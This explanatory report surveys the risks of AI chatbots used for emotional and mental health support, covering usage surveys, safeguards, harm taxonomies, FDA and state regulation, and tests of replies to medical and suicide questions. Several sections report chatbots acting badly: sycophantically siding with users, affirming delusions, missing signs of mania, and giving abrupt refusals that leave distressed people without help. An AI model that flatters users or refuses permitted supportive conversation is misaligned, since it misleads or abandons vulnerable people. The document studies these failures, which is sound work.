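# Risks of harm from AI used for emotional and mental health support, by level of clinical involvement

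## How people use AI for emotional support, and what counts as harm

People use artificial intelligence (AI) for emotional and mental health support in several ways. Some ask a chatbot about symptoms or treatments, as they would a search engine. Others tell it how they feel and continue the conversation for days or months. Some patients receive therapy from a chatbot while clinicians supervise. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, from coding to cooking. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, act as a friend, partner or character. Purpose-built mental health chatbots are designed or marketed specifically to provide support. Clinical involvement is the part that qualified mental health professionals play in designing a system, deciding who uses it, monitoring its use and intervening. It ranges from none to close supervision.

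People used chatbots for emotional support before large language models existed. Some used ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, which picked key words out of a user's message and turned them into open questions. Weizenbaum came to oppose the use of chatbots to treat mental disorders. Later programs such as Woebot and Wysa led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that aims to change habits of thought and action. Their scripts limited what a user could talk about. This limit does not apply to chatbots built on large language models, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

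### How a chatbot produces a reply

A scripted program chooses among replies that a person wrote in advance, while a large language model composes a new reply. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

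A model normally bases each reply on the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and sometimes notes from earlier chats. What a user has already written therefore affects the next reply, and two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Predicting text in this way does not guarantee that it is true, so a model can produce a fluent but false statement about a drug or a diagnosis, which researchers call a hallucination.

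A second stage of training makes the model usable for conversation. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Another model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This usually makes the chatbot more helpful and polite. But people often prefer a reply that takes their side to one that corrects them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement for its own sake. Sycophancy is this tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the model should not.

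Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic, which makes Claude, attributes this to training the model to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure and with a one-sided account. In a later stress test on relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6. The grader was itself a Claude model, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

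### Safeguards

Developers add safeguards, which are measures to prevent harmful replies or direct a user at risk towards help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes those in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to decline requests for self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language instead. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories, blocks replies that break the rules, with stronger protection for minors. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to give the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, when a user expresses suicidal intent. Claude's website and app use a banner for the same purpose, with helplines that Anthropic obtains from ThroughLine, a network covering more than 170 countries.

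Each of these safeguards can fail. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that trained behaviour could weaken in very long conversations. Making a classifier more sensitive helps it catch more people in danger, but it also interrupts more people who are not, and better engineering can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. A crisis message also relies on the user to act on it. As of August 2025, OpenAI's staff reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, but the company did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy.

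### How many people use chatbots for support

The best figures on young people come from a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. The share was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's summary of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). About as many respondents to the later survey, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

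The headline figure includes anyone who had ever sought such advice. Of these users, 43% sought it at least monthly, or about 8% of the whole age group. Use was more common among women and girls, people aged 18 to 21, and those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health, so chatbots also reach people already in contact with the health system. Most users had told nobody about it. About 92% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, though RAND notes that the ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice.

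Estimates for adults are higher and less certain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey by Ueda and colleagues in which 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That is hard to reconcile with 8% of young people doing so monthly. Age may explain part of the gap, but differences in the surveys' questions and recruitment probably explain more. The paper also cites a December 2025 survey of adults who had asked chatbots for any kind of health information, of whom 72% had used ChatGPT and only 15% had used a healthcare provider's product.

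Reddit posts give some idea of what people want from AI emotional support. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) analysed 5,126 posts from 47 mental health communities, written between November 2022 and August 2025. Roughly 70% described the writer's own use of AI for support, and the rest asked for advice or other people's experiences. Many came from communities for anxiety, trauma, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Most posts were neutral in tone, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones. Writers were most positive when the chatbot helped with a specific task or goal, while a feeling of closeness alone was only weakly linked to satisfaction. People who post in these communities are not typical users, and language models did most of the labelling.

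The same behaviour looks small when companies measure it as a share of their traffic. In about 6% of the Claude conversations Anthropic sampled in 2026, users sought personal guidance, a category that includes careers and money as well as health and relationships. In a June 2025 analysis, Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay together made up under 0.5% of conversations. These low shares are compatible with the surveys, since a person who uses a chatbot for work every day may ask it for comfort once a month.

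The main estimates of users in serious distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions; mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood.) Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and calculated that 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for each of the other two groups.

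These numbers are uncertain. Some users appear in more than one group, so adding the groups together would overcount the people in distress, and a sign in a conversation is not a diagnosis. The conversations are also rare, which makes them hard to measure accurately, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detection system wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag nearly 10,000 people per million in error, about 14 for every real case. OpenAI's actual error rates may be far lower, but when cases are this rare, a small change in method can greatly raise or lower the estimate.

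ChatGPT's weekly users have since grown to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than one billion by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The February update contained no new estimate of users in distress. If the October 2025 share still held, about 1.5 million of a billion weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

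### Harmful output and observed harm

These figures describe the state of users, who may have been just as distressed before opening the app, so they don't measure how many people chatbots have harmed. Harm comes in two forms that need separate evidence.

A harmful output is a reply that clinicians judge likely to make a user worse off, whether or not it hurts anyone. If a tester pretends to believe that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the chatbot agrees, the reply is a harmful output even though the tester is well. An observed harm is injury or deterioration in a real person, such as the death described in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Such a harm does not by itself show what part the chatbot played.

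A reply can also cause harm by what it leaves out. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says excitedly that two nights without sleep have made them invincible and able to drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity has said nothing prohibited, but it has missed a possible sign of mania and left a dangerous plan unchallenged. Such omissions are hard to catch with a filter that looks for prohibited content.

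Experts do not always agree on whether a reply is harmful. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count both harmful chatbot replies and actual injuries or deaths related to suicide and self-harm in the United States. Using OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations on these topics rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful replies fell even though their number rose. They found one individual case of actual injury or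 death for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, which is based on news reports.

The true number of injuries is almost certainly higher than the second set of numbers, because such databases contain only the cases reporters learn of. The first set is probably too high, because it relies on failure rates from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and the company states that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. The downward trend in the rate is more believable than the estimates in the millions.

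### Types of harm and the state of the evidence

For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched for research on every kind of mental health harm from chatbots built on large language models, not only suicide and self-harm. They identified 3,137 articles and included 119. As a scoping review, the paper maps what researchers have studied and does not try to calculate how large the effects are. It sorts the harms into five groups.

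| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological harm | Worsening suicidal thoughts or delusions; addiction; damage to a patient's relationship with their therapist |
| Relational and behavioural harm | Emotional dependence; withdrawal from other people; mistaking a chatbot for a real therapist |
| Cognitive and educational harm | Weaker critical thinking, memory or academic performance after heavy reliance on a chatbot |
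| Safety failures in replies | Hallucination; bias; sycophancy; poor responses to a crisis |
| Governance, privacy and structural risks | Exposure of health data; use of private disclosures for marketing; sudden shutdown of a service |

The first three groups are harms that people experience, safety failures are harmful outputs, and structural risks are conditions that make harm more likely. Some items belong in two groups. Emotional dependence, for example, can be both a psychiatric and a relational problem. Among the 32 articles that discuss harms in general without new data, data security was the most frequent concern, with 13 mentions, followed by hallucination and bias with 12 each. These counts reflect what worries researchers and don't measure how often users are harmed.

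Few of the 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support examined real use. Eighteen were vignette or benchmark tests, in which researchers submit prepared messages or case descriptions and rate the replies. These tests show that chatbots can misjudge how severe a case is and give inconsistent or inappropriate answers. But the messages may not resemble what people in distress write, and testers typically start a new chat, while real users often have months of history with the system. Real users may also ignore a bad reply. Only two studies examined exchanges between patients and chatbots. The only survey in the set suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content.

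Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". This is partly because researchers cannot ethically expose distressed people to replies they expect to be harmful. The evidence on the other topics varies. Experiments support some loss of performance when people hand mental tasks to a chatbot, studies of dependence are mostly correlational, and six of the seven articles on chatbots and psychosis are purely conceptual. The review set out to find harm, excluded research on benefits, and did not grade the quality of the included studies, so it cannot settle whether chatbots do more harm than good.

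Its searches ended in November 2025, and models have changed since. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a test of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. That test also used simulated users, so the effect of the improved replies on people is still unmeasured.

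## What distinguishes the three levels of clinical involvement

Sorting systems by clinical involvement is useful partly because a harmful reply is more dangerous when nobody qualified can notice it. But systems with different levels of involvement also tend to differ in the topics they cover and what their developers promise, so comparing them requires exact definitions.

### The definitions and the variables behind them

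An information-only tool answers questions about mental health but does not provide personal support or treatment. For example, it might list the common side effects of an antidepressant when someone asks for them. The term can describe how someone uses a system as well as the product itself, so ChatGPT can be an information-only tool for one person and not for another.

An emotionally engaged system is a chatbot that responds to the user's feelings over a continuing conversation, with no clinician overseeing it. Examples include companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots that someone regularly confides in.

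Clinically supervised therapeutic AI is meant to deliver treatment, and clinicians monitor its use and can interrupt it. A therapist who can read a patient's conversations but cannot pause the chatbot or contact the patient is not supervising it in this sense.

The three levels differ in how far the system engages with the user's emotions, what it claims to treat, and how much clinicians do, so they do not form a single scale. Clinicians' work has four parts: design, choice of patients, live monitoring and later review.

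| Level | Emotional engagement | Claim to treat | Clinicians' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-only tool | Little or none | None | Optional, such as checking the content |
| Emotionally engaged system | High | None, vague or explicit | Sometimes design; no oversight of use |
| Clinically supervised therapeutic AI | Usually high | Explicit, often for a named condition | Monitoring and the power to interrupt; usually design and choice of patients too |

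If engagement, the claim to treat and each of the four clinical tasks are yes-or-no questions, there are 64 possible combinations, and the three levels do not cover them all. For instance, an online insomnia course sold without a prescription fits none of the definitions, because it claims to treat a condition but involves no conversation and no clinician monitors its use.

Differences in harm between the levels can have several causes. If patients in a supervised trial come to less harm than users of a companion app, it may be because clinicians monitored them, because clinicians turned away the people at highest risk, or because the chatbot was limited to a narrow set of exercises. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by comparing the levels alone.

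### Brenner's six levels

Several published schemes rank the same systems, but each gives priority to a different variable. In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, the clinician Grant Brenner borrows the idea of AI Safety Levels (ASL) from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's levels rate how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Brenner instead rates uses of AI in mental health (MH) and attaches a restriction to each.

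| Level | What it covers | Risk | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-MH 1: No Clinical Relevance | General-purpose AI for everyday tasks | None listed | Basic ethics guidelines only |
| ASL-MH 2: Informational Use Only | Educational content and resources | Misinformation; dependency | Medical disclaimers and expert review; no personalised advice |
| ASL-MH 3: Supportive Interaction Tools | Supportive conversation, mood tracking, links to crisis help | Users mistake it for therapy; it misses high-risk cases | Human oversight; no use in settings for severely ill patients |
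| ASL-MH 4: Clinical Adjunct Systems | Decision support and structured assessments | Bias; over-reliance | Licensed professionals only; clinical validation and transparent algorithms |
| ASL-MH 5: Autonomous Mental Health Agents | Personalised therapeutic guidance | Psychological dependence; manipulation | Care shared with humans, mandatory oversight, limited autonomy |
| ASL-MH 6: Experimental Superalignment Zone | Advanced therapeutic reasoning with unknown capabilities | Unexpected behaviour; influence on a mass scale | Research settings only, with international oversight and a moratorium on release |

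Information-only tools correspond closely to Brenner's ASL-MH 2. Emotionally engaged systems resemble ASL-MH 3, but Brenner would require human oversight at that level, which these systems lack by definition. Most companion chatbots would therefore fail to meet the requirement for their level. Clinically supervised therapeutic AI is closest to ASL-MH 5.

A higher level does not necessarily mean more danger to the patient. A decision aid at level 4 could well be less risky than a supportive chatbot at level 3, because a professional uses it instead of the patient.

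General-purpose AI is harder to classify. Brenner cites a survey in which 48.7% of 499 American respondents had used large language models for psychological support in the past year, yet the scheme puts general-purpose AI at level 1, with no mental health restrictions. That makes sense if the level is based on what a developer built, but not if it is based on how people use it. Brenner calls the scheme a preliminary model and asks for an expert panel to develop it further.

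### The FDA's tiers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, starts from what a product's maker intends it to do. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation at the agency's advisory committee meeting that November, set out three tiers in order of increasing risk:

- Not a device: an app that offers daily motivational tips to reduce stress and encourage a positive outlook.
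- Enforcement discretion: an app that gives patients diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day", a coping technique to use when their anxiety rises. Such software may meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements because the risk is low.
- Regulated device: an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.

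The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the legal definition of a device covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The definition excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. "Intended use" means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution, so the label alone does not determine the intended use.

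The motivational app and the Skill of the Day could contain the same breathing exercise. They differ mainly in that the Skill of the Day is for patients with a diagnosis. The FDA applies the same approach to generative AI, although none of its three examples involves open conversation. A chatbot could offer a stress tip, a coping skill and something close to therapy within ten minutes.

Being a regulated device does not guarantee supervision either. The FDA requires a prescription for devices that people cannot use safely without a licensed practitioner, but a manufacturer may sell a device over the counter if it shows that people can use it safely on their own. The agency also distinguishes devices with a human in the loop from autonomous ones, and warns that a clinician may not know how to oversee a chatbot or may have no part in the patient's use of it.

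No chatbot has reached this top tier yet. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a review published by an app company, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

In August 2026, the FDA sought comment on a finer scheme in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the scheme's two axes. The activity axis runs from giving information that does not direct the user to act, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The consequence axis runs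 from limited to severe harm if someone relies on a wrong answer.

Recommending a cream for poison ivy scores low on this grid, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department scores high, though both replies only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would also judge realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat that begins with facts can shift to telling the user what to do. This approach fits chatbots better than the three tiers do, but the grid still has no axis for emotional engagement.

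### Schemes based on autonomy and guarantees

*Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2024) ranks systems by how much they do without human approval. It divides care into five tasks: triage (judging how urgent a case is), diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation. A low-autonomy system, such as software that writes up a psychiatrist's appointments, has a narrow scope, perhaps a single task, and needs approval for most actions. A high-autonomy system works across many tasks and needs approval for far fewer actions.

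In one of the paper's examples, a high-autonomy system sorts a clinic's waiting list of people with depressive symptoms. It provides supportive therapy to those whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis, and manages both medication and therapy for those with mild depression. People with moderate or severe depression also receive care in person. For a patient with mild depression, a psychiatrist supervises from a distance and intervenes only in a crisis or if symptoms get worse. The system contacts the psychiatrist when necessary, and either the patient or the psychiatrist can stop it. Grabb and colleagues present this as a concrete example to criticise and explicitly do not endorse it.

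Both that arrangement and a trial in which a clinician reads every message within minutes would count as clinically supervised therapeutic AI, so the category is very wide. When supervision is distant, the psychiatrist may learn of a crisis only if the system detects it.

*The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) groups uses by function instead. It rates the risk that users will trust a system inappropriately as lower for education, medium for assessment and higher for intervention. The ratings rise with the seriousness of the task, whether or not a clinician is present.

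*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) suggested four analogies for tools that people use without a clinician. The researchers interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and analysed more than 100 policy documents. The analogies differ in what the tool guarantees, and in whether its designer resembles the distributor of a finished product or the provider of a service whose quality affects the result.

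| | Designer as distributor | Designer as service provider |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees relief for a specific condition | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care provider |
| Promises general improvement, with little or no guarantee | Nutritional supplement | Yoga instructor |

A chatbot is like an over-the-counter drug if clinical trials have shown that it delivers cognitive behavioural therapy effectively. It is like a primary care provider if it also guarantees an effective referral whenever the therapy does not work. A journaling app that guides reflection but is not responsible for the outcome is like a yoga instructor.

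The experts prioritized different risks depending on the type of tool. For the drug and primary care types, they gave top priority to safety, effectiveness and equal access. For the supplement and yoga instructor types, they worried more about the tool keeping someone from seeing a psychiatrist or spending time with friends than about whether it worked.

The analogies overlap. Cooper and colleagues group a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy without guaranteeing the result with supplements at one point and with yoga instructors at another. The experts disagreed about whether a supplement-like tool can be responsible at all. Still, the scheme separates products that a single category of "emotionally engaged systems" would group together.

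Of these schemes, only the FDA's three tiers describe rules with legal force, and enforcement discretion is a policy the agency could change. Brenner's levels, the autonomy framework, the four analogies and the FDA's two-axis grid are proposals. Comments on the grid closed on 19 October 2026. In its paper on the grid, the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that it may need new powers for those on monitoring products after they reach the market.

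### Four hard cases

If someone tells a general-purpose chatbot about their divorce every evening and asks it to respond as a therapist would, it is an emotionally engaged system for that user, because the definition depends on how the conversation works. The same account may be an information-only tool when the user's daughter looks up a medicine. Under the FDA's tiers, the chatbot is probably not a device if the company never offered it for treatment. The experts in Cooper and colleagues' study had no analogy that made using one as a therapist responsible, since an off-the-shelf chatbot has no stated mechanism for helping.

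A company might instead sell an app as "wellness" even though its structured sessions closely resemble therapy. This app is also an emotionally engaged system, because that definition does not require a claim to treat. Its legal status is less clear, since the wellness label suggests the unregulated tier but the FDA can also consider the app's design. An app that opens each session with a depression questionnaire and then assigns exercises for depression gives the agency more grounds to regulate it than one that only chats.

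Clinicians might design an app's exercises, test its replies and write its crisis rules, but never see anyone's conversations. This is clinical involvement, and it could prevent many harmful outputs. But the work is done before anyone uses the app, so no clinician will notice if a particular user stops eating or grows more suspicious of their family. Without a clinician overseeing its use, the app is still an emotionally engaged system, and users should not take "designed by psychologists" to mean that a psychologist is monitoring their conversations.

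The most difficult case is a chatbot meant for treatment that a clinician prescribes to selected patients, but whose transcripts a clinician reads only days later. If the clinician reads them once a week, a worrying message waits three and a half days on average and up to seven. That may be soon enough to help a patient who is slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot, but not a patient who writes about suicide and may need help the same day.

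*Governance-ready AI in mental health* (Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues, 2026) separates acute failures within a single exchange from harms that accumulate over many sessions, a distinction it takes from earlier work by Nelson and colleagues. Weekly review can interrupt cumulative harms but not acute failures. The chatbot fully meets the definition of clinically supervised therapeutic AI only if it also has a faster route to a clinician, such as an alert to someone on call. Otherwise, the length of the delay before review describes its oversight better than the word "supervised" does.

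### Where state law draws the line

Illinois limits the most clinical uses of AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in effect since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and supplementary work, such as keeping records. If software records or transcribes a session for supplementary work, the patient must first receive written notice and give consent.

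In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans without the professional's review and approval. The professional also may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", which includes offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy in response to distress in a clinical or professional setting. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

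The legislature passed the ban because it wanted qualified people to deliver therapy. *Paranoid Android*, a summary by the law firm AGG, reports that clinicians made a related argument in comments to the FDA. They said AI cannot take on a therapist's duties of individual judgement and mandated reporting, the legal obligation to report suspected abuse.

The act exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy". The law firm HeplerBroom advises companies that provide AI for self-help not to claim to offer therapy or mental health services. It also notes that the act covers providers outside Illinois who serve Illinois residents. It is less clear whether an open-ended chatbot counts as self-help material. The act's definition of therapy includes any service meant to "improve" a person's mental health, which could describe many wellness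 apps.

If the exemption covers emotionally engaged systems, the act restricts them less than it restricts clinically supervised therapeutic AI. A therapist in Illinois may not let a chatbot counsel a client, even while watching every message, but a company could offer much the same chatbot to the public without supervision, as long as it did not call the service therapy. The act also leaves unclear how these limits apply to psychiatrists, because its definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians.

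Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, permits and regulates mental health chatbots. As enacted, it covers generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The law applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. It does not cover software that only delivers scripted content, such as guided meditations. Suppliers must tell users that they are talking to AI. They can gain a legal defence by following a written policy that, among other things, involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot.

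Utah's law therefore gives some credit for clinical work in design, while Illinois's rules depend on who conducts the therapy. The reasonable-person test also makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by relabeling its product. A product that looks and behaves like a therapist may be covered even if the company denies that it is one in the terms of service.

### Function or intended use

The research institute Data & Society wants regulators to go further in this direction. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that large language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. They write that many developers deliberately present chatbots as wellness or companionship products to avoid medical device rules. A product that simulates a session with a clinician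 or delivers structured psychotherapy therefore carries risks that its wellness label does not reflect.

Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, closed while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the closure partly to the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate such a system and partly to competition from language-model tools that did not seek approval. If a medical claim leads to years of expense and companies can attract users without one, they have good reason to avoid making it. Regulators who classify products by intended use would then look most closely at the companies that make medical claims and may miss the chatbot that most people use.

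Function also captures differences that product categories hide, because a specialised app can be badly designed and a general-purpose chatbot can handle a crisis well. Balcombe and colleagues cite an argument by Nelson and colleagues that regulators should ask not only whether a system is general-purpose or specialised, but also what developers trained it to do, for whom, over what period and with what harms.

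A counterargument is that intended use is easier to enforce. A regulator can read a company's advertisements, instructions and design documents before the product reaches anyone, and the company can know in advance which rules apply. Judging a chatbot by its function depends on private conversations that differ between users, and it also requires a threshold. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which is a great many people but a tiny share of use. If that share made ChatGPT a medical device, nearly every capable chatbot would probably become one, including those used mainly to write code. If it did not, the regulator would have to choose a cut-off and find a way to measure it.

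The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) support assessing risk by a system's independence and the consequences of its errors, but ask the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. The agency cannot replace that definition just because another would better describe users' behaviour.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because existing law already lets the FDA infer intent from a product's design and distribution. The FDA can use this to regulate therapy-like apps sold as wellness products, but it helps much less with general-purpose chatbots, whose design suits almost any task. For chatbots, the dispute is over whether a company that knows people use its product for therapy should count as intending that use. OpenAI knows, because it publishes estimates of how many users are in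 distress. But knowing about a use is different from promoting it, and a rule that ignored the difference might lead companies to make their chatbots refuse all emotional conversation, including the kind that helps.

A better rule would apply the intended-use test to determine who must prove that a treatment works, and the function test to determine who must handle a crisis safely. The second duty need not depend on whether the product is a medical device. Function should come first when estimating the risk to users. A label can affect how much a person trusts a chatbot, but someone in distress receives the same reply whether the company sells it as therapy, companionship or a writing assistant.

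## Harm from information-only tools

Of the three levels, information-only tools look the safest. They give little personal advice, and someone who briefly looks up a side effect forms little or no bond with the software. Experts can also check the content in advance, at least when the tool draws on a fixed set of answers. But a single answer can harm someone who acts on it, and these tools usually have no information about the person asking.

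### How one answer can do damage

The simplest way these tools can cause harm is by stating something false. If a chatbot wrongly says that people can stop an antidepressant overnight without any effects, a reader may stop taking theirs and suffer withdrawal symptoms.

Accurate information can also be dangerous for some readers. Advice on cutting calories is ordinary for many adults but may worsen an eating disorder. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders may see their behaviour as progress towards a goal and not as illness. They may therefore ask for diet tips without mentioning a disorder, or without knowing they have one, and checking the reply for accuracy might not reveal the risk.

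A Stanford-led study found that language models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, according to Digital Health Insights. If someone newly diagnosed with schizophrenia asks about the illness and the reply dwells on violence, they may hide the diagnosis or avoid treatment. That consequence is plausible, but the study evaluated only the models' replies, not what readers did next.

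Harm can also come from a missing referral. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parent who asks what to do about a suicidal child. Meta's Llama suggested asking the child directly about suicidal thoughts, which is sound advice, but did not tell the parent to take the child to an emergency department if the child was actively suicidal.

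A chatbot's refusal to answer can leave a person without help. The health economist Ryan McBain told the Harvard Gazette, in *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, that a chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts with sympathy and a helpline number rather than an error message or a statement that it cannot discuss the subject. Abrupt refusals may be harder on users who are attached to a chatbot, but they can fail first-time users too. A test that counts dangerous answers but not unhelpful refusals can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

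### Tests on general medical questions

Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby's fever. The study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026, covers general medicine, with 75 questions on internal medicine, 73 on children's health and 74 on women's health. Between September and December 2024, the researchers entered each question into the chatbots' public websites, without further instructions, and collected 888 answers.

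Physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash at 27.5%, GPT-4o at 31.5% and Llama, mostly version 3.1, at 43.2%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

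The most common fault was not asking about the patient's history. For example, all four chatbots gave problematic answers when asked what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, where a clinician would need to know how far along the pregnancy is. The answers were therefore often wrong because they lacked personal detail, even though that lack makes an information-only tool seem safe.

Asking a second chatbot would help only somewhat. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions (36%), and all four failed on nine. They usually failed on different questions, so comparing answers could reveal a disagreement, but the user would still have to work out which answer was right.

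Only one physician rated each question, so the study cannot show how often physicians would disagree. It also had no physician-written answers for comparison, and the researchers chose advice-seeking questions because those carry the most risk. The percentages should not be applied directly to mental health or to current models. Still, missing patient history probably matters at least as much in mental health, where clinicians learn about risk largely by asking.

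### Tests on suicide and other crises

McBain and colleagues tested whether chatbots could distinguish safe from dangerous questions about suicide. *Psychiatric Services* published the study in August 2025, and the fullest account of its design outside the journal is Petrova's (2025) *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated 30 questions by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers put each question to three chatbots 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or deflected, generalised or refused.

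| Risk of the question, as rated by clinicians | ChatGPT: direct answers | Claude: direct answers | Gemini: direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low, such as suicide statistics | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High, such as the lethality of methods | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high, such as requests for instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots recognised the most dangerous questions but did poorly on intermediate-risk ones. ChatGPT answered 73% of low-risk questions directly, a slightly smaller share than for high-risk questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very-low-risk ones. But the study used only 30 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

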